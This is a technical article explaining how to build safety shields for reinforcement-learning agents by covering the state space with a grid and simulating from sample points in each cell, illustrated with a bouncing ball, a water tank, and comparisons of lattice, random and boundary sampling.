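# Building safety shields for reinforcement learning by simulating a grid of states

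## What a shield is and why it is built from simulations

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, picks an action from a fixed list, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible. A shield is a separate rule that determines which actions the agent may take in each state. It excludes any action that could lead, immediately or later, to a state the designer considers unsafe. When the state consists of a few real numbers and the designer has only a program that simulates the system, the designer can still build a shield by dividing the space of states into small boxes, simulating from a few points in each box, and using the results to work out which boxes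 to avoid.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward after every accident, which makes accidents rarer but does not rule them out. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, trained agents to keep a simulated ball bouncing by hitting it with a hammer, with a penalty of 1 for each swing. When the penalty for letting the ball come to rest was 10, the agents learned to almost never swing, and the ball came to rest about five times in every 120-second run (a new ball replaced each one that stopped). With a penalty of 1,000, the ball still came to rest between 6 and 12 times per thousand runs.

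### The shield as a filter on actions

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety while it runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They require a shield to keep every run within the safety specification and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if that action could endanger safety. The shield can act during training or only afterwards, and this choice affects performance considerably.

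The simplest kind of specification is a set of allowed states, and it is the only kind we need from here on. We call this set the safety property and write it $\varphi$. A run is safe if every state in it belongs to $\varphi$.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why checking that the next state belongs to $\varphi$ is not enough. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. A level of 95 litres is acceptable, but opening the valve at that level could make the tank overflow, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close, with nothing flowing out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

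Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits by treating the future as a game. The controller picks an action, an opponent picks any outcome that the environment might produce, and the controller wins by never reaching an unsafe state. Playing this game on a computer requires a finite description of the environment that covers everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues assume this description already exists. An engineer can write one by hand for a water tank, but getting one takes most of the effort for a system that flies, collides and loses energy at random.

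### A ball that must not stop

A hybrid system combines continuous motion, usually given by differential equations, with sudden jumps. The standard example in this line of work is a bouncing ball. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models the ball with two numbers, its height $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second, positive upwards. In the air, $p' = v$ and $v' = -9.81$. When the ball touches the ground, its velocity changes sign and its speed is multiplied by a random factor drawn uniformly between 0.85 and 0.97.

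A player chooses between *hit* and *nohit* every 0.1 seconds, which is the decision period. A hit only works if the ball is at least 4 m up. If the ball is falling slower than 4 m/s, the hit speeds it up to 4 m/s; if it is falling faster, the hit does nothing. If the ball is rising at speed $v$, the hit sends it back down at a random velocity between $-v-4$ and $-0.9v-4$. The ball counts as dead when $p \le 0.01$ and $|v| \le 1$, and $\varphi$ is the set of all other states.

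A bounce that keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the ball's speed keeps $\beta^2$ of its height. If the ball drops from 7 m and loses as much speed as it can at each bounce, it rises to 5.06 m, then to 3.65 m. It can never be hit again, because a hit only reaches it above 4 m. It bounces for about ten more seconds, through states that $\varphi$ allows, and then stops. So the shield has to force a hit while the ball can still climb past 4 m, long before it reaches a state that $\varphi$ forbids.

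### The model in symbols

The mathematical frame is the Euclidean Markov decision process. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, give it in its shortest form, as a triple $(S, A, T)$:

- $S \subseteq \mathbb{R}^k$ is the state space, a closed and bounded set of points with $k$ coordinates.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions.
- $T$ assigns to each state $s$ and action $a$ a probability density over next states, so that $\int_{s' \in S} T(s,a)(s')\,ds' = 1$.

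For the ball, $k = 2$, a state is a pair $(p, v)$, and $A$ contains *hit* and *nohit*. One step of $T$ covers one decision period, which consists of the immediate effect of the action, the flight, and any bounce before the next choice.

A run is a sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ in which each step is possible, that is, $T(s_i, a_i)(s_{i+1}) > 0$. A shield is a function $\sigma$ from states to sets of actions such that every run with $a_i \in \sigma(s_i)$ for every $i$ stays inside $\varphi$. If an accident is possible under $\sigma$, however unlikely, then $\sigma$ is not a shield.

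A run lists states only at the moments of decision. Brorholt points out that the ball may therefore pass through an unsafe region between two decisions without breaking the rule, as long as it does not end the period there. The 2025 model avoids this problem by moving a ball that bounces too weakly to a discrete location named *Stop*, and the safety property is that the ball is never in *Stop*. The failure is then still recorded in the state at the next decision.

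### The exact finite game

$S$ contains infinitely many states, so the method covers it with a grid of finitely many boxes, the cells. Write $[s]$ for the cell that contains $s$. Cell $C$ leads to cell $C'$ under action $a$ if at least one state in $C$ can reach at least one state in $C'$ in one decision period. The successor set of $C$ under $a$ collects all such cells:

$$\mathrm{Succ}(C,a) = \{\, C' : T(s,a)(s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in C \text{ and some } s' \in C' \,\}.$$

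In the safety game on cells, the controller picks an action and the opponent picks any cell in the successor set. The controller wins if it never reaches a cell that contains an unsafe state. The safe cells are those from which the controller can win, and a finite computation finds them. The most permissive shield $\nu$ allows, in each cell, every action whose successor set contains only safe cells.

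What makes this worth doing is a theorem in the 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues: if $\nu$ is a shield for the finite game, then the rule $\sigma(s) = \nu([s])$, which looks up the cell of the current state, is a shield for the continuous system. The reason is short. Take any run of the ball that obeys $\sigma$ and replace each state by its cell. The step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ is itself a witness that $[s_i]$ leads to $[s_{i+1}]$, so the sequence of cells is a legal play of the game. The strategy $\nu$ keeps all its plays in cells that lie wholly inside $\varphi$. Hence every $s_i$ is in $\varphi$. (The run has to start in a safe cell, of course. Elsewhere the shield has nothing to offer.)

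The reverse does not hold, because the opponent has more freedom than the real ball. It may make one move as if the ball were near the top of a cell and the next as if it were near the bottom, though no single ball was ever at both points. This makes the finite game pessimistic, and more so with larger cells. For a simpler problem about covering a distance within a time limit, Brorholt found that cells of width 0.1 and 0.05 left no safe action even in the starting state, while cells of width 0.02 left at least one.

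### Why the exact relation is out of reach

The theorem is about the exact successor relation, and computing that relation means settling a question about infinitely many states for each pair of cells and each action. For the ball it is at least possible to write the question down. Let $F((p,v),t)$ be the position and velocity after $t$ seconds of free flight, and $P = 0.1$ the decision period. If the ball can bounce at most once in a period, then $C$ leads to $C'$ under *nohit* exactly when some $(p,v) \in C$ satisfies

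$$F((p,v),P) \in C' \;\lor\; \exists \beta \in [0.85, 0.97].\ \exists t' \le P.\ \exists v'.\ F((p,v),t') = (0,v') \land F((0,-\beta v'),P-t') \in C'.$$

Either the ball flies straight into $C'$, or it lands at time $t'$ with velocity $v'$, loses some speed, and flies into $C'$ in the time that remains. Since $F$ consists of polynomials, a result of Tarski gives a procedure that decides whether the formula is true, though it can take doubly exponential time. Brorholt tried this approach in the thesis. Eliminating the quantifiers worked for a ball in free flight, but once a bounce was possible, the algebra package Maple returned intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

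The ball is an easy case. Once the dynamics include trigonometric functions, formulas of this kind become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle all of them. Reachability for hybrid systems is also undecidable in general, though it is decidable for some restricted classes. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of timed automata, where every continuous variable is a clock that advances at rate 1, but such clocks cannot describe a falling ball. Other tools compute a guaranteed superset of the reachable cells, but they take much more computing time.

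### Simulating from chosen points

The substitute is a crude sampling procedure that picks finitely many points in the cell, applies the action at each, simulates one decision period, and records the cell in which each simulation ends. These cells make up the sampled successor set. The procedure only needs the simulator to return a next state for a given state and action, so the simulator can be a black box.

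Brorholt and colleagues call this the barbaric method and credit the term to Oded Maler, a hybrid systems researcher who co-wrote a 2003 paper on systematic simulation of continuous systems. Deshmukh also linked the word to Maler in a 2019 conference talk on cyber-physical systems, *Simulation-Based and Data-Driven Reasoning for CPS*, which placed the phrase "Barbaric Science from a Captive Poet" above a dedication to his memory.

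A cell is added to the sampled successor set only when a simulation reaches it, so if the simulator is numerically sound, every cell in the set is a true successor. The set may well miss other successors, because only finitely many of the starting cell's infinitely many points are simulated.

Because of this one-sided error, the theorem no longer applies. Each missing successor removes one of the opponent's moves, so any strategy that wins the exact game still wins the sampled one. All truly safe cells are therefore kept, but some unsafe cells may be classed as safe, and the shield may permit actions it should forbid.

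A shield built from too few sample points can be unsafe. In the 2023 experiments with the ball, on cells of width 0.02, a shield built from two points per dimension allowed an unsafe run. With four points per dimension, an agent choosing actions at random had no accidents in a million runs. Brorholt had earlier compared shields built from 16 and from 256 points per cell. They differed in 88 cells out of 520,000, and the 256-point shield was stricter. This is encouraging, but both shields came from sampling, so a successor that both missed would not appear in the count.

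Brorholt and colleagues suggest that small gaps may do no harm because the exact game is already pessimistic, which leaves some slack to absorb them. I would be more cautious if the stakes were high, because the slack comes from the grid and the gaps come from the sampling, so the two need not occur in the same cells.

### From a thesis to a tool

The 2022 thesis treated two problems and computed its shields in separate code, then loaded them into Uppaal Stratego, a program for learning and checking control strategies. The 2023 paper gave the general definitions and the theorem, and added three systems: a car that follows another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Its method still needed handwritten sampling code for each model. The 2025 tool, Uppaal Coshy, builds a shield from a single query, lets each dimension have its own cell width, handles decisions at irregular intervals, and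 compresses the finished shield into a decision tree. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 2023 method, and Brorholt and Galesloot are named on its code and data.

In order, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the variables that matter for safety, set bounds on each, and lay a grid of cells over the space between the bounds.
2. Mark as unsafe every cell that contains a state outside $\varphi$.
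3. Choose the points in each cell from which to simulate.
4. For every cell and every action, simulate one decision period from each point and record the cells reached.
5. Solve the safety game on the recorded successor sets by striking out cells that have no safe action left, until nothing changes.
6. Read off the shield: in each surviving cell, allow the actions whose recorded successors all survived.
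7. Train the agent under the shield, or place the shield over an agent that has already finished training.
8. Simulate many complete runs of the shielded agent and compute a confidence interval for the probability of an accident, a technique known as statistical model checking. If an unsafe run turns up, go back to a finer grid or more points.

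## Laying the grid over the state space

Before running any simulations, the designer chooses which variables the grid covers, how far it extends along each one, how wide the cells are, and where the first cell begins. A poor choice can produce a shield that allows no actions, or an unsafe shield that more simulation will not fix.

### Which variables to include

A simulator usually keeps more variables than a shield needs. The ball model in Coshy has the ball's height, velocity and location (in the air or in *Stop*). It also has a hit counter, a clock for the time since the last decision, and a location for the player. Brorholt and colleagues put only the ball's height, velocity and location into the grid. The counter records cost and has no effect on the motion. The clock reads 0 whenever a decision is due, and the player is always in the same location then, so neither is needed to tell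 one decision from another.

Their rule of thumb is that a designer may omit a variable that always has the same value when the agent acts, or one that only tracks performance. The tool's documentation, UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, is more cautious. It advises including every state variable except those, such as cost, that don't affect safety, and warns that leaving out any other may produce an invalid strategy.

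Omitting a variable can be dangerous because Coshy starts every simulation with that variable at its value in the model's initial state. Suppose the controller for the water tank from the previous section decides once a second, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. If the designer omits the timer and the valve is free to switch in the initial state, every simulation starts with the valve free to switch. Opening it at 97 litres appears safe, because the level reaches at most 99 litres before the next decision, when the simulated controller can close the valve again. But the real valve stays open for two more seconds, and the level may reach 103 litres in a tank that holds 100. More sample points would not help, since all of them would start with the same wrong timer value.

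Some systems therefore need several variables beyond the one that the safety limits apply to. In the oil pump model from the 2023 paper, the limits concern only the volume of oil in a tank, but oil consumption follows a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, and the pump must stay off for two seconds after it switches off. This model has the most dimensions of those in the paper, and Brorholt and colleagues needed 5 hours and 23 minutes to build its shield with four sample points per dimension.

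### Bounds, and what lies beyond them

Some problems have natural bounds. In the random walk, the simpler problem in Brorholt's thesis, a player must cover a distance of 1 before time 1. A fast move covers 0.17 in 0.05 units of time and a slow move covers 0.10 in 0.12, and chance can shift each of these numbers by up to 0.04 in either direction. The game ends once the distance or the time passes 1, so Brorholt extended the grid to 1.2 along both axes to catch any overshoot. (The longest fast move can actually end at 1.21, which makes the grid slightly too short, but a player at that point has already covered the distance.)

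The ball's speed and height have no such bounds, because a player can keep hitting it faster and higher. Brorholt allowed every action outside the grid and found by experiment how wide the grid's bounds had to be for the cells near the sides and the top to allow every action too.

Coshy instead adds one extra cell to the game, which stands for everything out of bounds. Any simulation that leaves the grid leads to this cell, and every action taken there leads back to it. The user chooses how Coshy treats it:

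1. Coshy raises an error if a simulation leaves the grid. This is the default.
2. Leaving the grid is always safe.
3. Leaving the grid is always unsafe.
4. Coshy samples some states outside the grid and treats the extra cell as unsafe if any of them violates the safety property.

For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues used heights from 0 to 11 m and velocities from −13 to 13 m/s. A ball can leave this range by falling too fast. Under option 4, Coshy samples states such as a ball in *Stop* at a height of 22 m with a velocity of 26 m/s. This state violates the property, so the extra cell becomes unsafe, even though no real ball reaches that state. The shield therefore forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast, since the hit could push it out of bounds. Option 2 gives a more permissive shield that allows those hits.

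For this ball, option 2 is the sensible choice. Even if a ball landing at 13 m/s loses as much speed as possible, it rebounds at 11.05 m/s and rises to 6.2 m, where the player can hit it again. The designer needs an argument like this because the game has no move from the extra cell back into the grid. The real ball does return, but solving the game does not show that it returns to a safe cell.

Option 2 would be a mistake in other systems. The water tank in UPPAAL's documentation has safe levels between 0 and 10, on a grid that runs from −1 to 11. If the level could rise by more than 1 in one decision period, it could jump from a safe cell straight out of bounds, and option 2 would count the overflow as safe.

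### Cell width and offset

Let $\gamma_i$ be the cell width in dimension $i$ and $\omega_i$ the offset, the point where the first cell begins. The cell with index $(j_1, \ldots, j_k)$ is the box

$$C_j = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \big[\,\omega_i + j_i\gamma_i,\ \omega_i + (j_i+1)\gamma_i\,\big).$$

Each interval includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, so every state belongs to exactly one cell. The shield finds that cell by computing $j_i = \lfloor (s_i - \omega_i)/\gamma_i \rfloor$ in each dimension, which takes the same time however many cells there are. The 2023 paper used a single width for all dimensions and no offset. In Coshy, the user writes the bounds and the number of intervals, which determine the width. For example, `v[-13, 13]:1300` divides the velocity into 1,300 intervals of width 0.02. Integer variables need only bounds, and locations need neither bounds nor a number of intervals.

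The offset matters because a single unsafe state makes its whole cell unsafe. The documentation's water tank has 24 intervals of width 0.5, which puts grid lines exactly on the safety limits 0 and 10. If the lines nearest to 10 were at 9.8 and 10.3 instead, the shield would lose the safe levels between 9.8 and 10. Even with grid lines on the limits, the shield loses the safe levels between 0 and 0.5, because that interval includes 0 and the property requires the level to be strictly above 0. This leaves 19 of the 24 intervals safe before the game begins.

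### Why wide cells can leave nothing safe

A shield has to treat all states in a cell alike, so if an action is dangerous from one corner of a cell, the shield forbids it throughout the cell, even if it is harmless everywhere else. Wide cells also strengthen the opponent.

In the random walk, a player who always moves fast covers at least 0.13 per move and takes at most 0.09 units of time. Even with the worst luck, eight moves cover 1.04 in 0.72 units of time, so the player always wins the real game. On the grid, the opponent can place the player at the lower edge of a cell for distance and the upper edge for time before each move. With cells of width 0.1, a move that covers 0.13 from the lower edge ends in the next cell, and the following move starts from the lower edge of that cell, so the player gains only 0.10 per move. The clock also advances by a whole cell, or 0.10, per move. After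 ten moves the player reaches distance 1 just as the time reaches 1, and loses.

The same calculation for the other widths gives the following results.

| Cell width | Cells in the grid | Distance per move | Time per move | Moves to reach distance 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grid | – | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8 | Wins at time 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | Loses |
| 0.05 | 576 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | Loses |
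| 0.02 | 3,600 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 9 | Wins before time 0.92 |

This matches Brorholt's results at the same three widths. Narrowing the cells does not always help. Going from a width of 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of cells but does not change the result, because 0.13 rounds down to 0.10 in both grids.

Sampling too few points per cell can hide that the cells are too wide. For a voltage converter with cells of width 0.05, Brorholt and colleagues obtained a shield from two sample points per dimension and saw no unsafe runs in testing. With three or four points per dimension, the starting state had no safe action, because the extra points revealed successors that the smaller sample had missed. With cells of width 0.02, the starting state was safe with two, three and four points. If a shield disappears when more points are sampled, the designer should therefore try narrower cells before going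 back to fewer points.

### What narrow cells cost

The number of cells is the product of the number of intervals in each dimension. Coshy's grid for the ball has 1,300 intervals for velocity, 550 for height and 2 locations, which makes 1300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. Half of them are in the *Stop* location and are unsafe from the start.

Halving the cell width in all $k$ continuous dimensions multiplies the number of cells by $2^k$. For the ball in the 2023 paper, going from width 0.02 to 0.01 raised the count from $9.0 \cdot 10^5$ to $3.6 \cdot 10^6$, and the computing time with four sample points per dimension rose from about 2 minutes to 19. The car-following model needed a width of 0.5 because the starting state had no safe action at width 1. This halving raised the count about eightfold, from $1.9 \cdot 10^5$ to $1.5 \cdot 10^6$.

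Adding variables increases the number of cells faster than narrowing the cells does. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give ten thousand cells, three give a million, and six give a trillion, which would fill a terabyte of memory at one byte per cell. Brorholt concluded that, because of its memory use, the method is most useful for systems with few dimensions and fixed bounds. Cells of unequal size can reduce the count, but a change of coordinates can reduce it much further when the designer knows something about how the system moves.

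### Changing the coordinates

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) starts with an oscillator, a point that circles the origin at a constant distance. On a coarse grid of squares, no cell is safe. Each square contains points at many distances from the origin, so the opponent can shift the point a little further in or out at each move until it reaches an unsafe region. If the grid instead divides the plane by angle and distance, the opponent can't move the point out of its band of distances.

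The general method needs a function $f$ from the original states to the new coordinates and an inverse $f^{-1}$ that leads back. The designer lays the grid over the new coordinates. To find where a sample point $z$ leads, the program

1. applies $f^{-1}$ to $z$, which gives an ordinary state,
2. simulates one decision period from that state as before, and
3. applies $f$ to the result and records the cell that contains it.

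The simulator itself stays as it was. In symbols, the exact successor set on the new grid is

$$\mathrm{Succ}_f(C,a) = \{\, [f(s')] : T(f^{-1}(z),a)(s') > 0 \text{ for some } z \in C \,\}.$$

In state $s$, the finished shield computes $f(s)$, looks up its cell, and allows the actions $\nu([f(s)])$. The safety theorem from the previous section still holds, with the cell of $f(s)$ in place of the cell of $s$.

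For the ball, the new coordinates are the mechanical energy per kilogram, $e$, and the velocity:

$$f(p,v) = \left(9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2,\ v\right), \qquad f^{-1}(e,v) = \left(\frac{e - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2}{9.81},\ v\right).$$

For a sample point with $e = 70$ and $v = -4.5$, the inverse gives a height of 6.10 m. After 0.1 seconds without a hit, the ball is at 5.60 m and falling at 5.48 m/s, and $f$ again gives an energy of 70. Of the two coordinates, only the velocity changes in free flight, so the ball stays in the same row of the grid and the opponent can change the energy only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. On the old grid, the opponent could change the energy at every decision, and a flight lasts for many decisions. At a speed of 10 m/s, two states in the same cell of that grid, with width 0.02, can differ in energy by about 0.4.

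The new grid also simplifies the edge of the safe set. The player can only hit the ball above 4 m, which requires an energy of at least 9.81 × 4 = 39.24. The energy never rises without a hit, so a ball below that value is lost at any velocity. This limit is a straight line along the rows of the new grid. On a grid of height and velocity, it is the parabola $p = 4 - v^2/19.62$, which rectangular cells can only approximate with a staircase. A ball that will land before the player can hit it again needs an energy of at least about 54.3, because a bounce may leave it with only 72% of what it had. This second limit is also a straight line on the new grid.

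Much wider cells are therefore enough. Brorholt and colleagues repeated the experiment in Coshy with 25 intervals for energies from 0 to 100 and 26 for velocity, so each cell was 4 units of energy by 1 m/s. Counting the ball's two locations separately, this gives 1,300 cells, 1,100 times fewer than before. The computation took 5 seconds, compared with 218 for the grid of heights and velocities, and merging neighbouring cells afterwards reduced the shield to 79 regions. The 2024 paper reports a reduction from 520,000 cells to 650, with a computing time of 1.3 seconds. Its count is half as large because it does not count the two locations separately.

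The new coordinates must still determine the state. Energy and height do not, because they leave two possible velocities for the ball, $v = \pm\sqrt{2(e - 9.81p)}$. A rising ball and a falling ball with the same energy and height would share a cell, although a hit affects them very differently. Energy and velocity do determine the state, but in about 28% of the area of Coshy's energy grid, $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$ exceeds $e$, and converting back gives a height below the ground. Simulations from such points have no physical meaning. If one of them adds a false successor to a cell that also contains real states, the shield can only become stricter.

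Brorholt and colleagues attribute the failure of coarse grids to poor alignment with the safety property or the dynamics. A good change of coordinates fixes one or both. Promising coordinates include quantities that stay constant between the agent's interventions, such as the ball's energy or the oscillator's distance from the origin, and those that make the edge of the safe set parallel to an axis. They used polar coordinates again for a satellite. In all three case studies, the transformed grid outperformed the ordinary one by several orders of magnitude.

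The satellite and ball examples both relied on knowledge of the physics. For the third example, a cart that has to balance a pole, Brorholt and colleagues fitted a polynomial without such knowledge. If a fitted curve $y = h(x)$ follows the edge of the safe set, the coordinates $(x,\ y - h(x))$ turn that edge into a straight line, and adding $h(x)$ to the second coordinate recovers the original state. The designer must first know roughly where the edge lies, though, which may require computing a first shield on an ordinary grid.

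## Choosing which points in a cell to simulate

A cell contains infinitely many states, and the program can simulate only some of them. The designer can space the points evenly, use only the corners of the cell, draw the points at random, or place them only on the cell's boundary. The choice affects which successors the simulations find and what the designer can claim about those the simulations miss.

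### The evenly spaced lattice

Coshy puts $n$ points along each dimension, so a cell with $k$ continuous dimensions gets $n^k$ points. For $n \ge 2$, the spacing in dimension $i$ is $d_i = \gamma_i/(n-1)$, and the points in cell $C_j$ are

$$(\omega_1 + j_1\gamma_1 + q_1 d_1,\ \ldots,\ \omega_k + j_k\gamma_k + q_k d_k), \qquad q_i \in \{0, 1, \ldots, n-1\}.$$

The last point in each dimension would fall on the upper end of the interval, which belongs to the next cell, so Coshy moves it slightly inward. With $n = 3$, a two-dimensional cell gets its four corners, the midpoints of its sides and its centre.

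Coshy also uses these points to decide which cells are unsafe before the game begins. It checks the safety property at each point and counts the cell as safe if every point passes. For the ball, this check is exact because each cell lies either wholly inside *Stop* or wholly outside it. If the property is a numerical limit, Coshy can miss a thin unsafe strip between the points.

A lattice has a point in every box-shaped region of the cell whose sides are at least as long as the spacing. To bound the successors of the states between lattice points, the designer also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that two states at distance $h$ end at most $Lh$ apart. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) shows for smooth systems that if every possible input lies within $h$ of a sampled one, padding the estimated set by $Lh$ covers everything reachable. If the dynamics jump inside a cell, no such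 constant exists, because two states on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close and still end far apart.

The number of simulations is

$$\text{cells} \times \text{actions} \times n^k \times m,$$

where $m$ is the number of times the program repeats each simulation to capture random outcomes. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues used $n = 3$ and $m = 1$, which gives 1,430,000 × 2 × 9 × 1, or about 26 million simulations. Their random walk has only 40,000 cells, but with $n = 4$ and $m = 20$ it also needs about 26 million.

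In two dimensions, simulating extra points adds little computing time. On the 2023 grid for the ball, with cells of width 0.02, Brorholt and colleagues needed 110 seconds with $n = 2$, 134 with $n = 4$, 242 with $n = 8$ and 663 with $n = 16$. The formula $100 + 2.2n^2$ seconds matches all four times to within two seconds. About 100 seconds therefore went to work that does not depend on $n$, and each additional point per cell added 2.2 seconds. In six dimensions, going from $n = 2$ to $n = 4$ would raise the number of points per cell from 64 to 4,096.

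### Corners only

With $n = 2$, the lattice contains only the cell's corners. Corners often lead to the most extreme outcomes, and in systems that preserve the order of states, the outcomes from two opposite corners provably bound those from every other state in the cell. But states between the corners can reach cells that no corner reaches.

One cell of width 0.02 covers the states in which the ball is between 0.38 and 0.40 m up and falling at between 8.98 and 9.00 m/s. If the player does not hit the ball and the bounce takes away as much speed as possible, the ball is rising again 0.1 seconds later.

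| Starting point | Height after 0.1 s | Velocity after 0.1 s | Cell reached (height; velocity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 m, −9.00 m/s | 0.452 | 7.418 | 0.44–0.46; 7.40–7.42 |
| 0.38 m, −8.98 m/s | 0.451 | 7.403 | 0.44–0.46; 7.40–7.42 |
| 0.40 m, −9.00 m/s | 0.438 | 7.457 | 0.42–0.44; 7.44–7.46 |
| 0.40 m, −8.98 m/s | 0.436 | 7.442 | 0.42–0.44; 7.44–7.46 |
| 0.39 m, −8.99 m/s (centre) | 0.444 | 7.430 | 0.44–0.46; 7.42–7.44 |

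Simulating from the cell's four corners reaches two cells, and simulating from its centre reaches a third cell. A full calculation shows that the states in this cell can reach five cells. Simulating from the lattice points reaches three of them with $n = 3$, four with $n = 4$, and all five with $n = 5$.

Most such gaps are harmless, because the missing cell lies between two recorded ones and is usually safe if they are. Near the edge of the safe set, it may not be. When Brorholt and colleagues tested shields with a random agent, the one that allowed an unsafe run had cells of width 0.02 and was built by simulating only their corners ($n = 2$). At the same width, the shields built with $n = 4$, 8 and 16 passed. With cells of width 0.01, even $n = 2$ passed, but that shield took almost 17 minutes to compute, more than seven times as long as the one with $n = 4$ at width 0.02, so adding points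 took less computing time than shrinking the cells.

### When more lattice points find less

A lattice with more points may miss unsafe behavior that a smaller one found, because changing $n$ moves almost all of the points. Suppose that a one-dimensional cell runs from 0 to 1, and that the system reaches an unsafe cell only from starting points in the window $[0.45, 0.50)$. A smaller lattice may have a point in this window while a larger one has none.

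| $n$ | Spacing | Lattice points nearest the window | Window found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0, 0.500 | No |
| 12 | 0.091 | 0.455 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.083 | 0.417, 0.500 | No |
| 14 | 0.077 | 0.462 | Yes |
| 17 | 0.063 | 0.438, 0.500 | No |
| 21 | 0.050 | 0.450 | Yes |

No lattice with fewer than 12 points has a point in the window. The 12-point lattice does, but the 13-point lattice does not, so the program no longer records the unsafe successor. The largest lattice that misses the window has 19 points. From $n = 21$ on, the spacing is no larger than the window, so a miss is impossible. A designer who went from 12 points to 13 and saw the shield become more permissive might well wrongly conclude that the smaller sample had made it too strict.

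Nested lattices avoid this problem because each new lattice keeps all the old points and adds more between them. Lattices are nested whenever the new $n - 1$ is a multiple of the old one. The simplest sequence halves the spacing each time, giving $n = 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, \ldots$ In the example above, this sequence has no point in the window until $n = 33$, which adds 0.469, but every later lattice keeps that point. The program can also keep its earlier results and simulate only the new points, so in two dimensions going from $n = 3$ to $n = 5$ takes 16 new simulations per cell and action instead of 25.

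With nested lattices and a deterministic simulator, adding points can only enlarge the successor sets, so the shield can only become stricter. If the shield stays the same over several refinements, that is some evidence that the sample is dense enough, though it could still miss a range of states with other successors if that range is narrower than the current spacing. The values 4 and 8 from the ball experiment do not give nested lattices under Coshy's formula, since in a two-dimensional cell the two lattices share only the four corners.

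### Random points

The program can instead draw $M$ points independently from one probability distribution over the cell, such as the uniform distribution. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) build their successor sets this way for a deterministic black-box simulator in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*. They record the cells that the simulations reach, just as in the lattice method.

Independent draws permit a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound on the missed mass, which is the probability that a new random point in the cell leads to a cell absent from the recorded successor set. If a large share of the cell led to unrecorded successors, many independent draws would very probably have hit that share already. After enough draws, the designer can therefore state with confidence $1 - \delta$ that the missed mass is at most some small $\mu$. For a ship with 3,375 cells and 64 actions, the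 bound that Devonport and colleagues use requires at least 23,655 points per cell and action to keep the missed mass to at most 10%. That makes about 5.1 billion simulations, and building the finite game took 18 hours.

A fixed lattice gives no bound on the missed mass at confidence $1 - \delta$, however many points it has. That confidence is a probability over random draws of the sample points, and a lattice has the same points every time. For example, a simulator could lead to safe cells from every lattice point and to an unsafe cell from everywhere else. The missed mass would then be 100%, and repeating the procedure would again find only safe cells. A single random point would almost certainly lead to the unsafe cell.

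Random points often miss successors that come from a small part of the cell. On Coshy's energy grid for the ball, one cell covers energies from 48 to 52 and upward velocities from 5 to 6 m/s. The ball is high enough for a hit to work in only 0.17% of this cell's area, in one corner. A hit there sends the ball down at between about 8.5 and 9 m/s, while everywhere else in the cell the ball keeps rising. A lattice with $n = 2$ finds this successor because it has a point in that corner. Random sampling would need almost 1,800 points for a 95% chance of finding it. Missing this successor is harmless because the hit gives the ball energy, but a PAC bound with $\mu = 0.01$ would allow the same omission if the outcome were fatal.

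*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small missed mass does not limit how far the missed region can lie from the states that the simulations reached. A stronger goal is for every reachable state to have a simulated endpoint within some distance $r$. An extension of that work, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), shows that halving $r$ multiplies the number of random points needed by about $2^k$, and that in the worst case no method based only on independent endpoints can avoid this growth. The result covers starting sets with corners, such as boxes, and sharper corners require more points. A box fills only $1/2^k$ of a small ball centred on one of its corners, so few random points land near the corners, where extreme outcomes often begin.

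Both papers assume a continuous flow without jumps. In the earlier one, Liu and colleagues also chose points adaptively, using the endpoints found so far to pick informative new points. On a simulated robot arm, this improved accuracy for a given number of points, but accuracy still fell as the number of dimensions grew.

A designer can combine the two methods by recording successors from both a small lattice and $M$ random points. The lattice covers the corners, and the PAC bound from the random points still holds because adding successors to the record cannot increase the missed mass.

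### Points on the boundary only

For some systems, the program only needs to simulate from points on the faces of a cell. If the motion follows a differential equation with a unique solution and the state never jumps, two different states can never merge, and running time backwards recovers the starting state. The map from a state to the state one decision period later is then a homeomorphism, meaning that the map and its inverse are both continuous. It sends the boundary of a cell onto the boundary of the cell's image and the interior onto the interior, so simulating from the faces traces the outline of the states reachable from the cell in one period.

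Researchers first used this fact to verify differential equations. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) applied it to invertible neural networks in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*. To prove that the outputs of a two-input network were safe, they needed 10,000 pieces when they divided the whole input square, but 400 when they divided only its boundary.

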